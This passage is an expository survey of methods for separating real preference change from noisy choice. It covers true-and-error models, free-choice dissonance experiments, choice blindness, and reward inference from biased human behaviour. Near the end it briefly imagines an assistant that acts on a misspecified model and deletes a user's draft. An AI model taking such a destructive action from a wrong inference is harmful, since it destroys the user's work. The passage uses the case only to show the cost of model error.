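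By Birnbaum's account, Cha, Choi, Guo, Regenwetter and Zwilling (2013) conceded that a method based on proportions would give wrong results in his hypothetical examples, but replied that his own method was no better. They argued that the standard true-and-error model also implies independent answers, and that it would become untestable if it let people change their preferences between blocks. They also disputed his evidence, arguing that his statistical tests might raise false alarms at an unknown rate and that the violations of independence did not replicate within the same participant.

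The algebra supports Birnbaum. Answers are independent if a person has only one true preference, and he says Cha and colleagues took this case for the standard model. But with a mixture of preferences, as in the second row of the table above, independence would predict noodles twice in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of sessions, while the true-and-error model predicts 50%. Ruth's two answers are related because both depend on what she prefers that day, even though her errors are independent of each other. The model is testable because it requires the two kinds of reversal to be equally common.

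The evidence is mixed. When Birnbaum reanalysed the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, reversals increased with the gap for 17 of the 18 participants, but the trend was significant for only nine. He defends his test by pointing out that in his critics' own simulation, its false-alarm rate was 4.7%, close to the nominal 5%. Birnbaum and Wan's simulations may explain why the violations don't always replicate. They simulated 20 participants whose preferences drifted, with 20 sessions each. One of their two tests detected the drift in only seven participants, and the other in only five. A small study can therefore miss a real change, which is a reason to doubt negative results but not to count them as evidence of change.

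The student who switched to a circular pattern gave the same circular answers on both replicates 35 times out of a possible 120. The test based on proportions would not have detected this pattern, because the totals for the four sets of gambles were 1.78, 1.78, 1.58 and 1.52.

Still, the case against independence is stronger than the case for true-and-error theory, because practice, fatigue or memory could also make answers depend on earlier ones. The true-and-error model failed its test of fit for three of the 22 students in 2021, including the one who switched. That many failures would be very unlikely if the model were correct.

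### Does everyone err at the same rate?

So far we have assumed that people who prefer soup make errors as often as people who prefer noodles. In *TEMAP2.R*, Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018) allow these error rates to differ. They suggest, for instance, that someone in a risk-seeking mood might also be impulsive and make more errors. They used data from 107 people who answered each of two questions twice. According to expected utility theory, which values a gamble by its average utility, a person should either take the safer option in both questions or the riskier one in both. But 43 people took the riskier option in the first question and the safer one in the second both times they answered. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca concluded that this pattern was not just the result of errors. They favoured the simplest true-and-error model, which has a single error rate for both questions.

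In *Bayesian methods for analyzing true-and-error models*, Lee (2018) reanalysed the data by calculating how well each model would have predicted them in advance. He also rejected expected utility theory with any number of error rates. But he found almost no evidence about how many error rates there should be. If all six models start out equally likely, the one with a single error rate ends up with a probability of about 51%, and the one in which errors depend on both the question and the person's true preference with about 35%. Lee calls evidence this weak "not worth more than a bare mention", a phrase he takes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

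Lee's estimates of what people preferred were similar under each of the true-and-error models he used, so the main conclusion does not depend on the choice of model. The estimate of c is more sensitive to that choice. If people who prefer noodles choose by mistake more often than people who prefer soup, someone whose preference changes also changes error rate, and the simple formula no longer holds exactly.

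### Memory, fatigue and quick changes of mind

The method depends on people answering each replicate afresh. Suppose instead that nobody's taste changes and everyone errs 10% of the time. Between sessions, 18% of answers reverse. Within a session, 44% of people remember their first answer and repeat it, so only the other 56% can contradict themselves, and the reversal rate falls to 10%. The assistant would observe the same 10% and 18% as in the running example and conclude that one person in ten had changed preference. The test of fit would not detect the problem, because the two kinds of reversal would still be equally common.

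Researchers try to keep people from remembering their earlier answers by separating the repeated questions. In Birnbaum and Bahra's second study, at least 107 other trials came between two presentations of the same problem. In the 2021 study, a session had only 26 trials, and the students saw each problem 60 times in two hours. They could easily have remembered some of their answers, even from one session to the next. If these memories faded gradually, reversals would increase with the gap even if no preference had changed. Birnbaum reports that in his work with Bahra, answers still violated independence at the widest spacing they tried. This makes it less likely that memory explains all of the consistency, but it doesn't show how much memory does explain.

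Fatigue has the opposite effect. Suppose people err 5% of the time on the first replicate and 15% on the second, when they are tired, and that 10% of them really change preference between sessions. They then reverse 18.5% of their answers within a session. If the researcher compares only the first answers from each session, the reversal rate between sessions is 17.6%, so it looks as though nobody has changed. The researcher can correct for this by comparing the first answer in one session with the second answer in the other, so that each comparison includes one answer given when fresh and one given when tired. The rate between sessions becomes 24.8%, and the formula returns the correct value, c = 0.10.

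No such remedy exists if people change their minds during the session. If 5% change between the two replicates and 10% change between sessions, the method counts the quick changes as errors and estimates c at under 6%. In simulations that Birnbaum cites, where preferences changed within sessions, the tests correctly rejected the model and the conclusions about transitivity were still right. But a wrong error rate affects estimates of how often preferences change more than it affects conclusions about whether they are circular.

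### Three sessions instead of two answers

If the assistant asked Ruth about soup and noodles twice in one morning, she would certainly remember. The sociologist David Heise proposed a method in 1969 that needs no replicates, only the same question on three occasions. He developed it for surveys, where researchers want to know whether an attitude has changed or the questionnaire is unreliable. Let ρ₁₂ be the correlation between people's answers in sessions 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs. Then

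reliability = ρ₁₂ · ρ₂₃ / ρ₁₃

stability from session 1 to session 2 = ρ₁₃ / ρ₂₃

stability from session 2 to session 3 = ρ₁₃ / ρ₁₂

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude, and stability is the correlation between people's true attitudes in two sessions. The method compares answers from three sessions, two at a time, which gives three correlations. It works because errors in the answers weaken all three correlations equally, while changes in attitude accumulate and so weaken the correlation between the first and last sessions the most.

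If the two dishes in the example are equally popular, the correlation between two sessions is 1 − 2r, reliability is (1 − 2e)², and stability is 1 − 2c. The three populations that were indistinguishable after two sessions differ in the third.

| Error rate e | Change probability c per step | Reversals between neighbouring sessions | Reversals between sessions 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 18% | 18% |
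| about 0.053 | 0.10 | 18% | 24.4% |
| 0 | 0.18 | 18% | 29.5% |

For the middle row, the correlations are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.512. The reliability is 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.512 = 0.80, which gives e ≈ 0.053, and the stability is 0.512 / 0.64 = 0.80, which gives c = 0.10. In effect, the method extrapolates the reversal rate back to a gap of zero, where only errors cause reversals, while replicates measure that rate directly.

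Heise's method also needs more data. Even with 1,000 people, the estimated error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The method assumes that the question is equally reliable in all three sessions, that errors are unrelated, and that a change between sessions 2 and 3 has nothing to do with what happened earlier. The sessions can be weeks apart, so memory is less of a problem than with replicates.

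The assumption about later changes fails when preferences vary between sessions without lasting change. Suppose all the users are like Ruth on her swimming days. They reverse 10% of their answers within a session and 18% between any two sessions, however far apart. Heise's formula gives a stability of 1, so it treats all the variation between sessions as error. The replicates instead give c = 0.10 for every pair of sessions. An assistant with both kinds of data could infer that its users make few slips and that their preferences vary, but that the changes don't accumulate over time. It should then look for a circumstance that differs between the sessions instead of replacing an old preference with a new one.

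## When noise was mistaken for preference change: the free-choice experiments

For about fifty years, psychologists measured people's preferences twice, with a choice in between, and treated the difference as a change in preference. Jack Brehm introduced the experiment in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of goods, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, they rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this effect *spreading* and the design the *free-choice paradigm*.

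The usual explanation came from Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*. Someone who chooses soup has to give up whatever was good about the noodles, which is uncomfortable, and liking the noodles less eases the discomfort. Daryl Bem's rival theory, *self-perception*, held that people work out what they like partly by observing what they choose. In both theories, choosing soup makes Ruth like soup more. Researchers reported the effect in four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and patients with amnesia.

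In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed.

### Spreading from stable preferences

Suppose 100 users of Ruth's assistant rate both soup and noodles 7 out of 10. Ratings are noisy, so users who rate two dishes equally may still prefer one. Half of these users value both dishes at 7, while the other half value their favourite at 8 and the other dish at 6. These values never change, and the errors in the ratings average zero. Users with a favourite choose it nine times in ten, and the others choose at random.

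| Users | True values | Dish chosen | Average gap in the second rating (chosen minus rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 and 7 | either | 0 |
| 45 | 8 and 6 | their favourite | +2 |
| 5 | 8 and 6 | the other dish | −2 |

The average gap in the second rating is (45 × 2 − 5 × 2)/100 = 0.8 points. It was zero in the first rating, so a psychologist would report spreading of 0.8 points, although nobody's preferences have changed.

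This happens because the choice contains information that the first rating missed. The second rating is a new measurement of the same values, so it tends to agree with the choice. More generally, let g be the later rating of soup minus the later rating of noodles. Among people who gave the same first ratings,

E[g | chose soup] > E[g] > E[g | chose noodles]

This holds even if preferences are stable, as long as the first ratings leave some doubt about what people like and those who like soup better are more likely to choose it. So anyone who sorts people by a noisy choice and then measures them again should expect the new measurement to move towards the choice.

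Brehm's control group rated the items twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem. To compare the groups, researchers calculated how much the rating gap grew in favor of the initially higher-rated item, and left out everyone who had chosen the lower-rated item, typically about a quarter of the choosers. Their first ratings were the most likely to be wrong. The control group still contained people like them, because nobody knew what its members would have chosen.

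Chen and Risen's clearest example is a study by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third one. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had made no first choice. Egan and colleagues expected 50% if choosing had no effect. But a child who takes sticker A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C only in the first ranking. If the three rankings are equally likely, the child should take B about a third of the time.

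### Choosing after both rankings

Chen and Risen then tested how much spreading would appear before people had chosen. In their first study, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half of them chose before the second ranking, and half after it. The second group didn't know the choice was coming, so it could not have affected their rankings.

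Chen and Risen measured spreading by adding the number of places the chosen print rose to the number the rejected print fell. Spreading averaged 2.20 places when people chose after the first ranking and 1.75 when they chose after the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and Risen also analysed the data in Brehm's way, leaving out people in the first group who chose the lower-ranked print and ignoring the second group's choices. This produced a statistically significant effect of choosing (p = 0.046), which most psychologists would have counted as evidence for dissonance.

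The choice in this study may not have mattered enough to cause dissonance, since students made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters. In a second study, 100 students each expected to receive the print they chose. Spreading was 1.94 places for those who made their choice between the two rankings and 0.94 for those who chose after both (p = 0.06). About half of the apparent effect was present even when the choice came too late to cause it, and the rest may have been a real effect of choosing. Both studies were small, and even the first could not rule out an effect of a full place.

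The control group shows that the choice did not cause its spreading, but it doesn't show that noise did. If someone's taste shifted between the two rankings, the second ranking and the later choice would both follow the new taste. Chen and Risen tried to rule this out. They reasoned that if rankings perfectly measured a changing preference, the first ranking would not help predict the choice once the second was known. They report that it did help, but their figures do not really support this. In the first study's control group, 31 people put the same print ahead both times, and three of them (10%) then chose the other one. Nine people reversed the order in their second ranking, and one (11%) then chose the original favourite. If most reversals were noise, we would expect more of the nine to go back. Nine people are too few to settle the question, and tastes in art probably don't change much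 in a few minutes. But the argument for noise then assumes that preferences stay fixed within a short session, which is the same assumption that lets us use replicates to measure errors.

### A false theorem about a flawed design

Chen and Risen also presented a theorem that stable preferences will always produce positive spreading if ratings are unbiased but imperfect and preferences at least partly guide choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved the theorem false in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*.

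The mistake is in how Chen and Risen treated pairs that people rated unequally. They assumed that if someone first rates soup two points above noodles, the expected gap in the second rating is also two points. But for some of these people, noise exaggerated a smaller gap, which will tend to shrink in the second rating. Suppose everyone in such a group truly values soup one point more than noodles, and 90% of them choose it. For the 90%, the gap shrinks from two points to one, which counts as spreading of −1. For the 10% who choose noodles, the rejected dish's lead shrinks by a point, which counts as +1. The average is −0.8, so the two dishes seem to move closer together.

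Alós-Ferrer and Shi's own counterexample satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions. The true value of one item is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and that of the other 2, 3 or 4. Each rating is one point too low with probability b and one point too high with the same probability. With b = 0.2 and a 10% chance of choosing the less preferred item, their formulas give spreading of about +0.47 points for pairs with equal first ratings, but −0.2 for pairs in which the second item was rated two points higher. They also prove that the original claim does hold for equal ratings, provided that equal ratings don't guarantee true indifference and that the errors in ratings and choices are independent. In that case,

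expected spreading = p₁·d₁·q₁ + p₂·d₂·q₂

Here p₁ is the share of people who truly prefer the first item, d₁ is how much more they value it on average, and q₁ is their chance of choosing it minus their chance of choosing the other. The second term uses the same quantities for people who prefer the second item. In the lunch example, each dish's term is 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total is 0.8.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is invalid, since a sound experiment should find no change in people whose preferences never change. But they think the older literature as a whole is still informative. They argue that if stable preferences can produce spreading in either direction, decades of positive results suggest another cause, unless journals rejected the negative ones.

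This defence is weaker than it looks, because the bias was clearly positive in the type of experiment that Chen and Risen ran. Going by their averages, the gap between the 7th and 9th prints, initially two places, shrank by only about 0.1 places in the first control group and 0.02 in the second, with a margin of error of more than half a place. The mathematical step that does not hold in general therefore roughly held for their participants. Similar experiments would have repeatedly produced positive spreading even if no preferences had changed.

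### A bias that imitates the theory

Dissonance theory also drew support from the finding that spreading was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, which makes sense if people only need to justify a close choice. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with ten artificial participants, 80 items and true preferences that never changed. Difficult choices still produced spreading, and easy ones produced almost none. In an easy choice, the first ratings already make it fairly clear which item the person prefers, so the choice adds little information.

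The simulation also reproduced a finer detail. When participants chose between two attractive items, most of the spreading came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when they chose between two unattractive items, most of it came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Noise can produce this pattern because very high ratings are often inflated by chance and tend to be lower the next time, while very low ratings tend to rise. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because people need to justify rejecting something good or choosing something bad.

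Noise also affects comparisons between groups. When people choose more randomly, their choices reveal less about their preferences, and the bias produces less spreading. An experimenter who tells one group that their choice is important may just make them choose more carefully, which would increase spreading without changing anyone's preferences. The bias could also explain the spreading found in patients with amnesia, which seemed to show that people adjust their preferences without remembering what they chose. Chen and Risen's control group showed spreading in ratings made before they chose, when they had no choice to remember.

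### What remains after the correction

Researchers have since used several designs to separate the effect of choosing from what a choice reveals about existing preferences. Some use Chen and Risen's control. Others use choices that reveal nothing about preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen for two milliseconds, and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only nonsense, so the choice could not reflect a preference. Participants still rated the destination they thought they had chosen more highly afterwards, but not when a computer had made the choice.

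A third design pairs one of two equally rated items with something better, so the participant will probably reject it, and the other with something worse. Izuma and Murayama object that each of these choices still reveals a little about the item, especially if the analyst drops the people who chose unexpectedly. They consider the design valid only if the analysis includes every participant and classifies the items by the expected choices.

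Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of d = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. (Cohen's d is a difference between averages divided by the standard deviation.) An earlier meta-analysis of mostly uncorrected research had reported 0.61. A much larger analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. It found d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that publication bias explained the effect. Choosing therefore does seem to change preferences modestly. But if some corrections leave part of the bias in place, as Izuma and Murayama suspect of the third design, combining many studies won't remove that bias.

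The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports an experiment with real payments in which participants first chose between two gambles. The experimenters randomly decided whether a given gamble would be clearly better or clearly worse than its partner, so they could steer the choice without learning anything about participants' tastes. They conclude from the later choices that the effect of merely choosing doesn't seem to be a concern for economics, at least for decisions under risk. This result is reassuring for studies of gambles like Birnbaum's, but the experiment is a weaker test of dissonance, because someone who rejects an obviously worse gamble has nothing to regret.

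Recent work has not settled the cause. *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes* (Rybina, Colosio and colleagues, 2023) used snack foods and included pairs that participants chose between only after both ratings. The researchers report replicating the general effect. Applying a weak current to reduce activity in a frontal brain area linked to conflict made the change smaller, but only for rejected snacks. They acknowledge that their samples, 17 people in that experiment and 19 in a companion one, may have been too small. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested a different classic experiment, in which people who agree to write an essay against their own opinion are supposed to move towards the essay's position. The replication failed, though Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*,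 agrees with critics that this does not disprove dissonance theory. The failure bears more on why choosing might change preferences than on whether it does.

### Choices that people never made

A more striking test is to make people believe that they chose the option they rejected. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of these choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. In three of the six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only about a third of these swaps, even counting the ones they mentioned suspecting afterwards. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Johansson and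 colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

The participants later chose between the same pairs again. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time without a swap, 57% after a swap, and 44% after a swap they hadn't detected. Noise can't explain this difference, because the experimenters assigned the swaps at random and people whose cards were not swapped were very consistent. When participants finally rated each face separately, they rated their original choice 1.2 points higher than the other face on a ten-point scale without a swap, but only 0.2 points higher after one.

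Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether participants had come to like the rejected face just from looking at it for longer. They openly gave some participants the rejected face to hold for ten seconds. These participants repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had been tricked. The difference was only just significant (p < 0.05), and the tests treat several choices by the same person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The tricked participants may also have remembered which face they had supposedly chosen and tried to be consistent. The separate ratings make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they don't exclude it.

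Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception over dissonance, partly because, in a related study, the pupils of people who missed a swap showed no sign of surprise. They suggest that believing one has made a choice matters more than making it. If so, an ordinary slip could also change a preference. Suppose Ruth prefers soup but taps noodles by accident, doesn't notice, and later takes the order as a sign that she likes noodles. Her first order was a choice error, but she may order noodles the following week because she has come to prefer them.

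## Modelling the mistakes explicitly

Most of the methods so far treat mistakes as random. But many mistakes follow a pattern, as when people give in to temptation or act on a false belief. An analyst who can describe the pattern can try to infer someone's mistakes and preferences together.

Noisy rationality is too simple for this, because it cannot even tell a stronger preference from a more careful choice. Under noisy rationality, the odds of Ruth choosing soup over noodles depend only on a product:

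log [P(soup) / P(noodles)] = β · [u(soup) − u(noodles)]

Suppose Ruth used to choose soup 70% of the time and now chooses it 90% of the time. The log-odds have risen from 0.85 to 2.20, so if only one of the two factors changed, it grew 2.6-fold. Ruth may like soup more, or she may have started reading the menu properly. Observing more lunches would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which factor had grown.

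Researchers who train AI systems on human comparisons often fix β at 1. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that researchers can usually ignore β because rescaling the reward function has the same effect as changing β. Fixing β does no harm when an assistant has to order one lunch, but it matters when we compare two periods, because β may have differed between them.

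As long as β is positive, only a reversed majority shows that Ruth's ranking of the two dishes has changed. (This applies to long-run shares. Over a dozen lunches, a majority can easily reverse by chance.)

A third dish provides a partial check. Suppose Ruth also used to choose soup over salad 60% of the time. If β alone had grown, the log-odds for this pair would also have grown 2.6-fold, and she would now choose soup 74% of the time. If the share is still 60%, her utilities must have changed, even though her ranking has not. This check assumes that β is the same for every pair of dishes, and Birnbaum's example of the trips to Paris and Rome gives us reason to doubt that.

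### Temptation and false beliefs

A person with *present bias* gives extra weight to immediate rewards. The simplest model multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor b between 0 and 1. If b = 0.9, $110 tomorrow counts as $99, so the person takes $100 today. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the factor applies to both amounts and the person prefers the $110. On day 30, they switch to the $100. An observer would record a reversal, although neither the utility function nor b has changed.

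*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses a smoother version called *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd. A larger k means more impatience. In the paper's examples, someone walks across a small grid of streets to get lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker takes the shortest route towards the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. The other branch was closer to the starting point, so this would be an odd route for someone who had set out to get a doughnut.

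A simplified example with a single doughnut shop shows how impatience could produce this route. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 10. At the start, the doughnut shop is five steps away and the café seven. The doughnut counts as 6/6 = 1 and the meal as 10/8 = 1.25, so the walker sets off for the café. Four steps later, the doughnut shop is one step away and the café three. Now the doughnut counts as 6/2 = 3 and the meal as 10/4 = 2.5, so the walker stops for a doughnut.

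If we know k and the value of a doughnut, we can also work backwards from the route to the value of the meal. The meal must be worth more than 8, or the walker would not have set off for the café, and less than 12, or they would have resisted the doughnut. We can therefore infer from the route that this person prefers the café, even though they ate a doughnut.

Evans and colleagues call this walker *naive*, because the walker fails to foresee the temptation. A *sophisticated* walker with the same preferences foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. In their model, the value of taking action a in state s, seen from a distance of d steps, is

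EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The walker chooses among actions by noisy rationality, using the values at d = 0. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive walker expects to weigh future options as they look from here, while the sophisticated one knows that the discounting will start afresh at every step.

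The model represents beliefs as probabilities, such as the chance that the noodle shop is open, which the walker updates on seeing new evidence. A hypothetical person therefore consists of a utility function, a set of beliefs, a type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting), an impatience k and a rationality parameter β. Evans and colleagues give each component a uniform prior over a limited range and apply Bayes' rule:

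P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) · P(person)

They compute this for every combination on a grid of possible values, which gives a joint probability for preferences, beliefs and biases. If the walker who stopped for a doughnut knew all about the restaurants, two explanations remain. Either the choices were very noisy, or the walker was naive and liked the café somewhat more than the doughnut shop.

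A false belief is another possible explanation for a choice. Suppose a walker takes the long way round to the café, and the noodle shop is closed. The walker may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The model allows for both explanations at once. The route is evidence of a strong liking for noodles only if the walker thought the shop was open.

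In a third example, the same person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model still gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because they reached it by the long detour that a sophisticated person would take to avoid temptation. This probability rises if the analyst starts out thinking that very noisy choices are less likely.

### Do people draw the same conclusions?

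Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café, then saw one of the two routes and rated four explanations for it. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the direct route and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. In a second experiment, people saw no earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. The same three kinds of explanation scored highest for the people and the model. False beliefs and simple preferences scored above temptation, which makes sense because temptation produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities, like the range from 8 to 12 above.

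In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two doughnut meals and the one café meal, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but the margin of error was seven points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. An even split would still count against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

The walkers were fictional, so neither the model's inferences nor people's could be checked against a true preference. The experiments show that the model makes roughly the same assumptions that people make about each other, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. One of the shared assumptions is normative. The model treats undiscounted utility as what the person wants and the pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. Someone who thinks the pull is part of what people want could say that the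 walker's preference changed on the way, and that description would fit the route equally well.

### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases people might have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each move. To infer an unknown reward, they held the trained network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the person's behaviour.

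Without further assumptions, this runs into the impossibility theorem. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar environments. They then add one of two further assumptions. The first is that the analyst already knows what the person wants in some tasks, so the network can learn the bias there and apply it elsewhere. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the researchers can push the network towards optimal planning while it learns the planner and the rewards together.

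Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated walkers, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the planner, even when the analyst knew some of the rewards. They conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, researchers will need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

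Better neural planners might reverse this result, as Shah and colleagues recognise. Their first assumption, that the planner stays the same across tasks, is a more lasting difficulty because people may use different shortcuts in different tasks. The method lets only the reward function vary between tasks. If an analyst treated Ruth's lunches before and after the reversal as two tasks, the method would therefore attribute the difference to her preferences, even if she had only become more impulsive.

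### Using a known mistake to find the preference

Economists often worry that once they allow for mistakes, they can explain any behaviour and will end up imposing their own values. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, reply that a good theory of the mistake lets us recover the preference from the behaviour. They begin with a weak assumption about preferences, usually that people prefer more money to less, and use it to infer beliefs from bets. They then compare those beliefs with the facts and, if the two differ, look for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour elsewhere.

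Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and someone can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins a dollar with probability 55%, while a correct bet on tails wins it with probability only 45%. If they bet on tails anyway, they must believe that tails is more likely than heads, unless a dollar is worth more to them after tails. The belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely is called the *gambler's fallacy*.

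Now suppose that after six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they ask for the opposite. Both times, they asked for blueberries on the outcome they thought more likely, so an observer who knows about the fallacy can infer that they prefer blueberries. Without knowing about it, an observer might think that their taste in berries depends on the coin.

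The same approach can reveal mistakes about one's own future choices. Before lunch, Ruth could bet on whether she will choose salad or pie, and receive a few pence if she is right. The sum must be too small to influence her choice. If she always bets on salad but takes the pie, and would have committed herself to salad if she could, Köszegi and Rabin would infer that she wants to eat salad and overestimates her self-control. One lost bet would be much weaker evidence, because her taste might have changed unexpectedly. Köszegi and Rabin admit that the method works less well when the later choice is partly random, since Ruth may then bet on salad to give herself an incentive to resist the pie.

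People's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they have a known bias than when they are rational. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe a walker who can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational walker stays away whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell which one they prefer, but an optimistic walker takes the risk and shows their preference by heading for the larger reward.

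All of this depends on having the right theory of the mistake. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit herself to the plan, but asks for anaesthetic during labour. If she had underestimated the pain, the doctor should respect her later choice, but if she lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, the doctor should follow her earlier plan. Both theories explain her behaviour. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other predictions on which the two theories disagree, but that takes time, and the doctor has to decide during labour.

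They also point out that ordinary revealed preference relies on assumptions that we cannot test by observing choices. For example, it assumes that people rank options the same way whether they choose for themselves or somebody else chooses for them. An assistant relies on this assumption whenever it orders Ruth's lunch.

### Separating goals from expectations

Developers of AI systems often show people two short pieces of an AI agent's behaviour and ask which is better. Each piece is a *partial trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions that stops before we know how things turn out. The usual model assumes that people compare the rewards earned within each piece. Knox and colleagues give an example where this seems wrong. In one piece, a car has lost no reward yet but is about to crash into a wall. In the other, a car scrapes the wall and escapes. The first piece has the higher reward,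 but most people would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge each piece of behaviour by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model did in a grid-world experiment, but it assumes the judges can recognise a good decision. Someone with false beliefs about the environment may call a bad decision good, and an analyst who assumes those beliefs are correct will mistake the false belief for a goal.

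Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, handle this by giving expectations their own term. They assume that people score a piece of behaviour by

Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

where the sum is the reward earned so far and V(s_T) is what the person expects to follow from the final state. V may be completely wrong. Their theorem assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over whole futures, and that the person compares two pieces by comparing the futures they imagine following from each. They also assume that the starting point has no lasting influence on the imagined future. Any pair (r, V) that reproduces all of the person's choices between pieces then contains a reward function r that correctly ranks whole futures.

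We can separate r from V by first comparing two pieces that end in the same state. The person expects the same future after both, so V cancels out and the choice depends only on r. Comparing pieces that end in different states then provides information about V.

Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believes that the robot can leave through one wall and re-enter through the opposite one, and so places a high value on every corner. Although the two made different choices, the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far more than anyone would want to answer. Comparisons with a shared ending made learning faster.

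The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation is not evidence that real people choose that way. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people with false beliefs judge by regret instead, neither their own model nor the two earlier ones reliably recovers those people's goals.

Their idea could still help with Ruth, although they do not test this use. The assistant could ask her to compare "soup, and no allergic reaction" with "noodles, and no allergic reaction". If she picks the soup but has been ordering noodles, the peanut rumour is probably the reason. If she used to pick the soup in this comparison and now picks the noodles, a changed taste is more likely.

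### What a wrong model costs

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and finishes late. She most likely underestimated how long it would take. An analyst who models her as present-biased might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete her draft so that she could write it again.

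This analyst's model assumes the wrong kind of bias. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how much error a slightly wrong model of the person can cause in the inferred reward. Let θ* be the person's true reward parameters and θ̃ those the analyst infers. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed probabilities of each action.

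Their first result is discouraging. When actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any data set, there is a true choice rule arbitrarily close to the model that makes the squared error of θ̃ more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible parameters. Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and we see them set it to 1. They like low settings, but they hugely overvalue a tiny range near 1. The range is so narrow that it hardly affects their behaviour overall, so the model is almost right. But our only observation falls inside it, so we conclude that they like high settings.

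Hong and colleagues think that such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, since the bias has to sit exactly where the data are. They prove a more encouraging result under two assumptions. The data must determine the reward parameters uniquely. The log-probability of each action must also be strongly concave in those parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

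E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average divergence between the true and assumed choice rules at θ*, over the states that the person visits.

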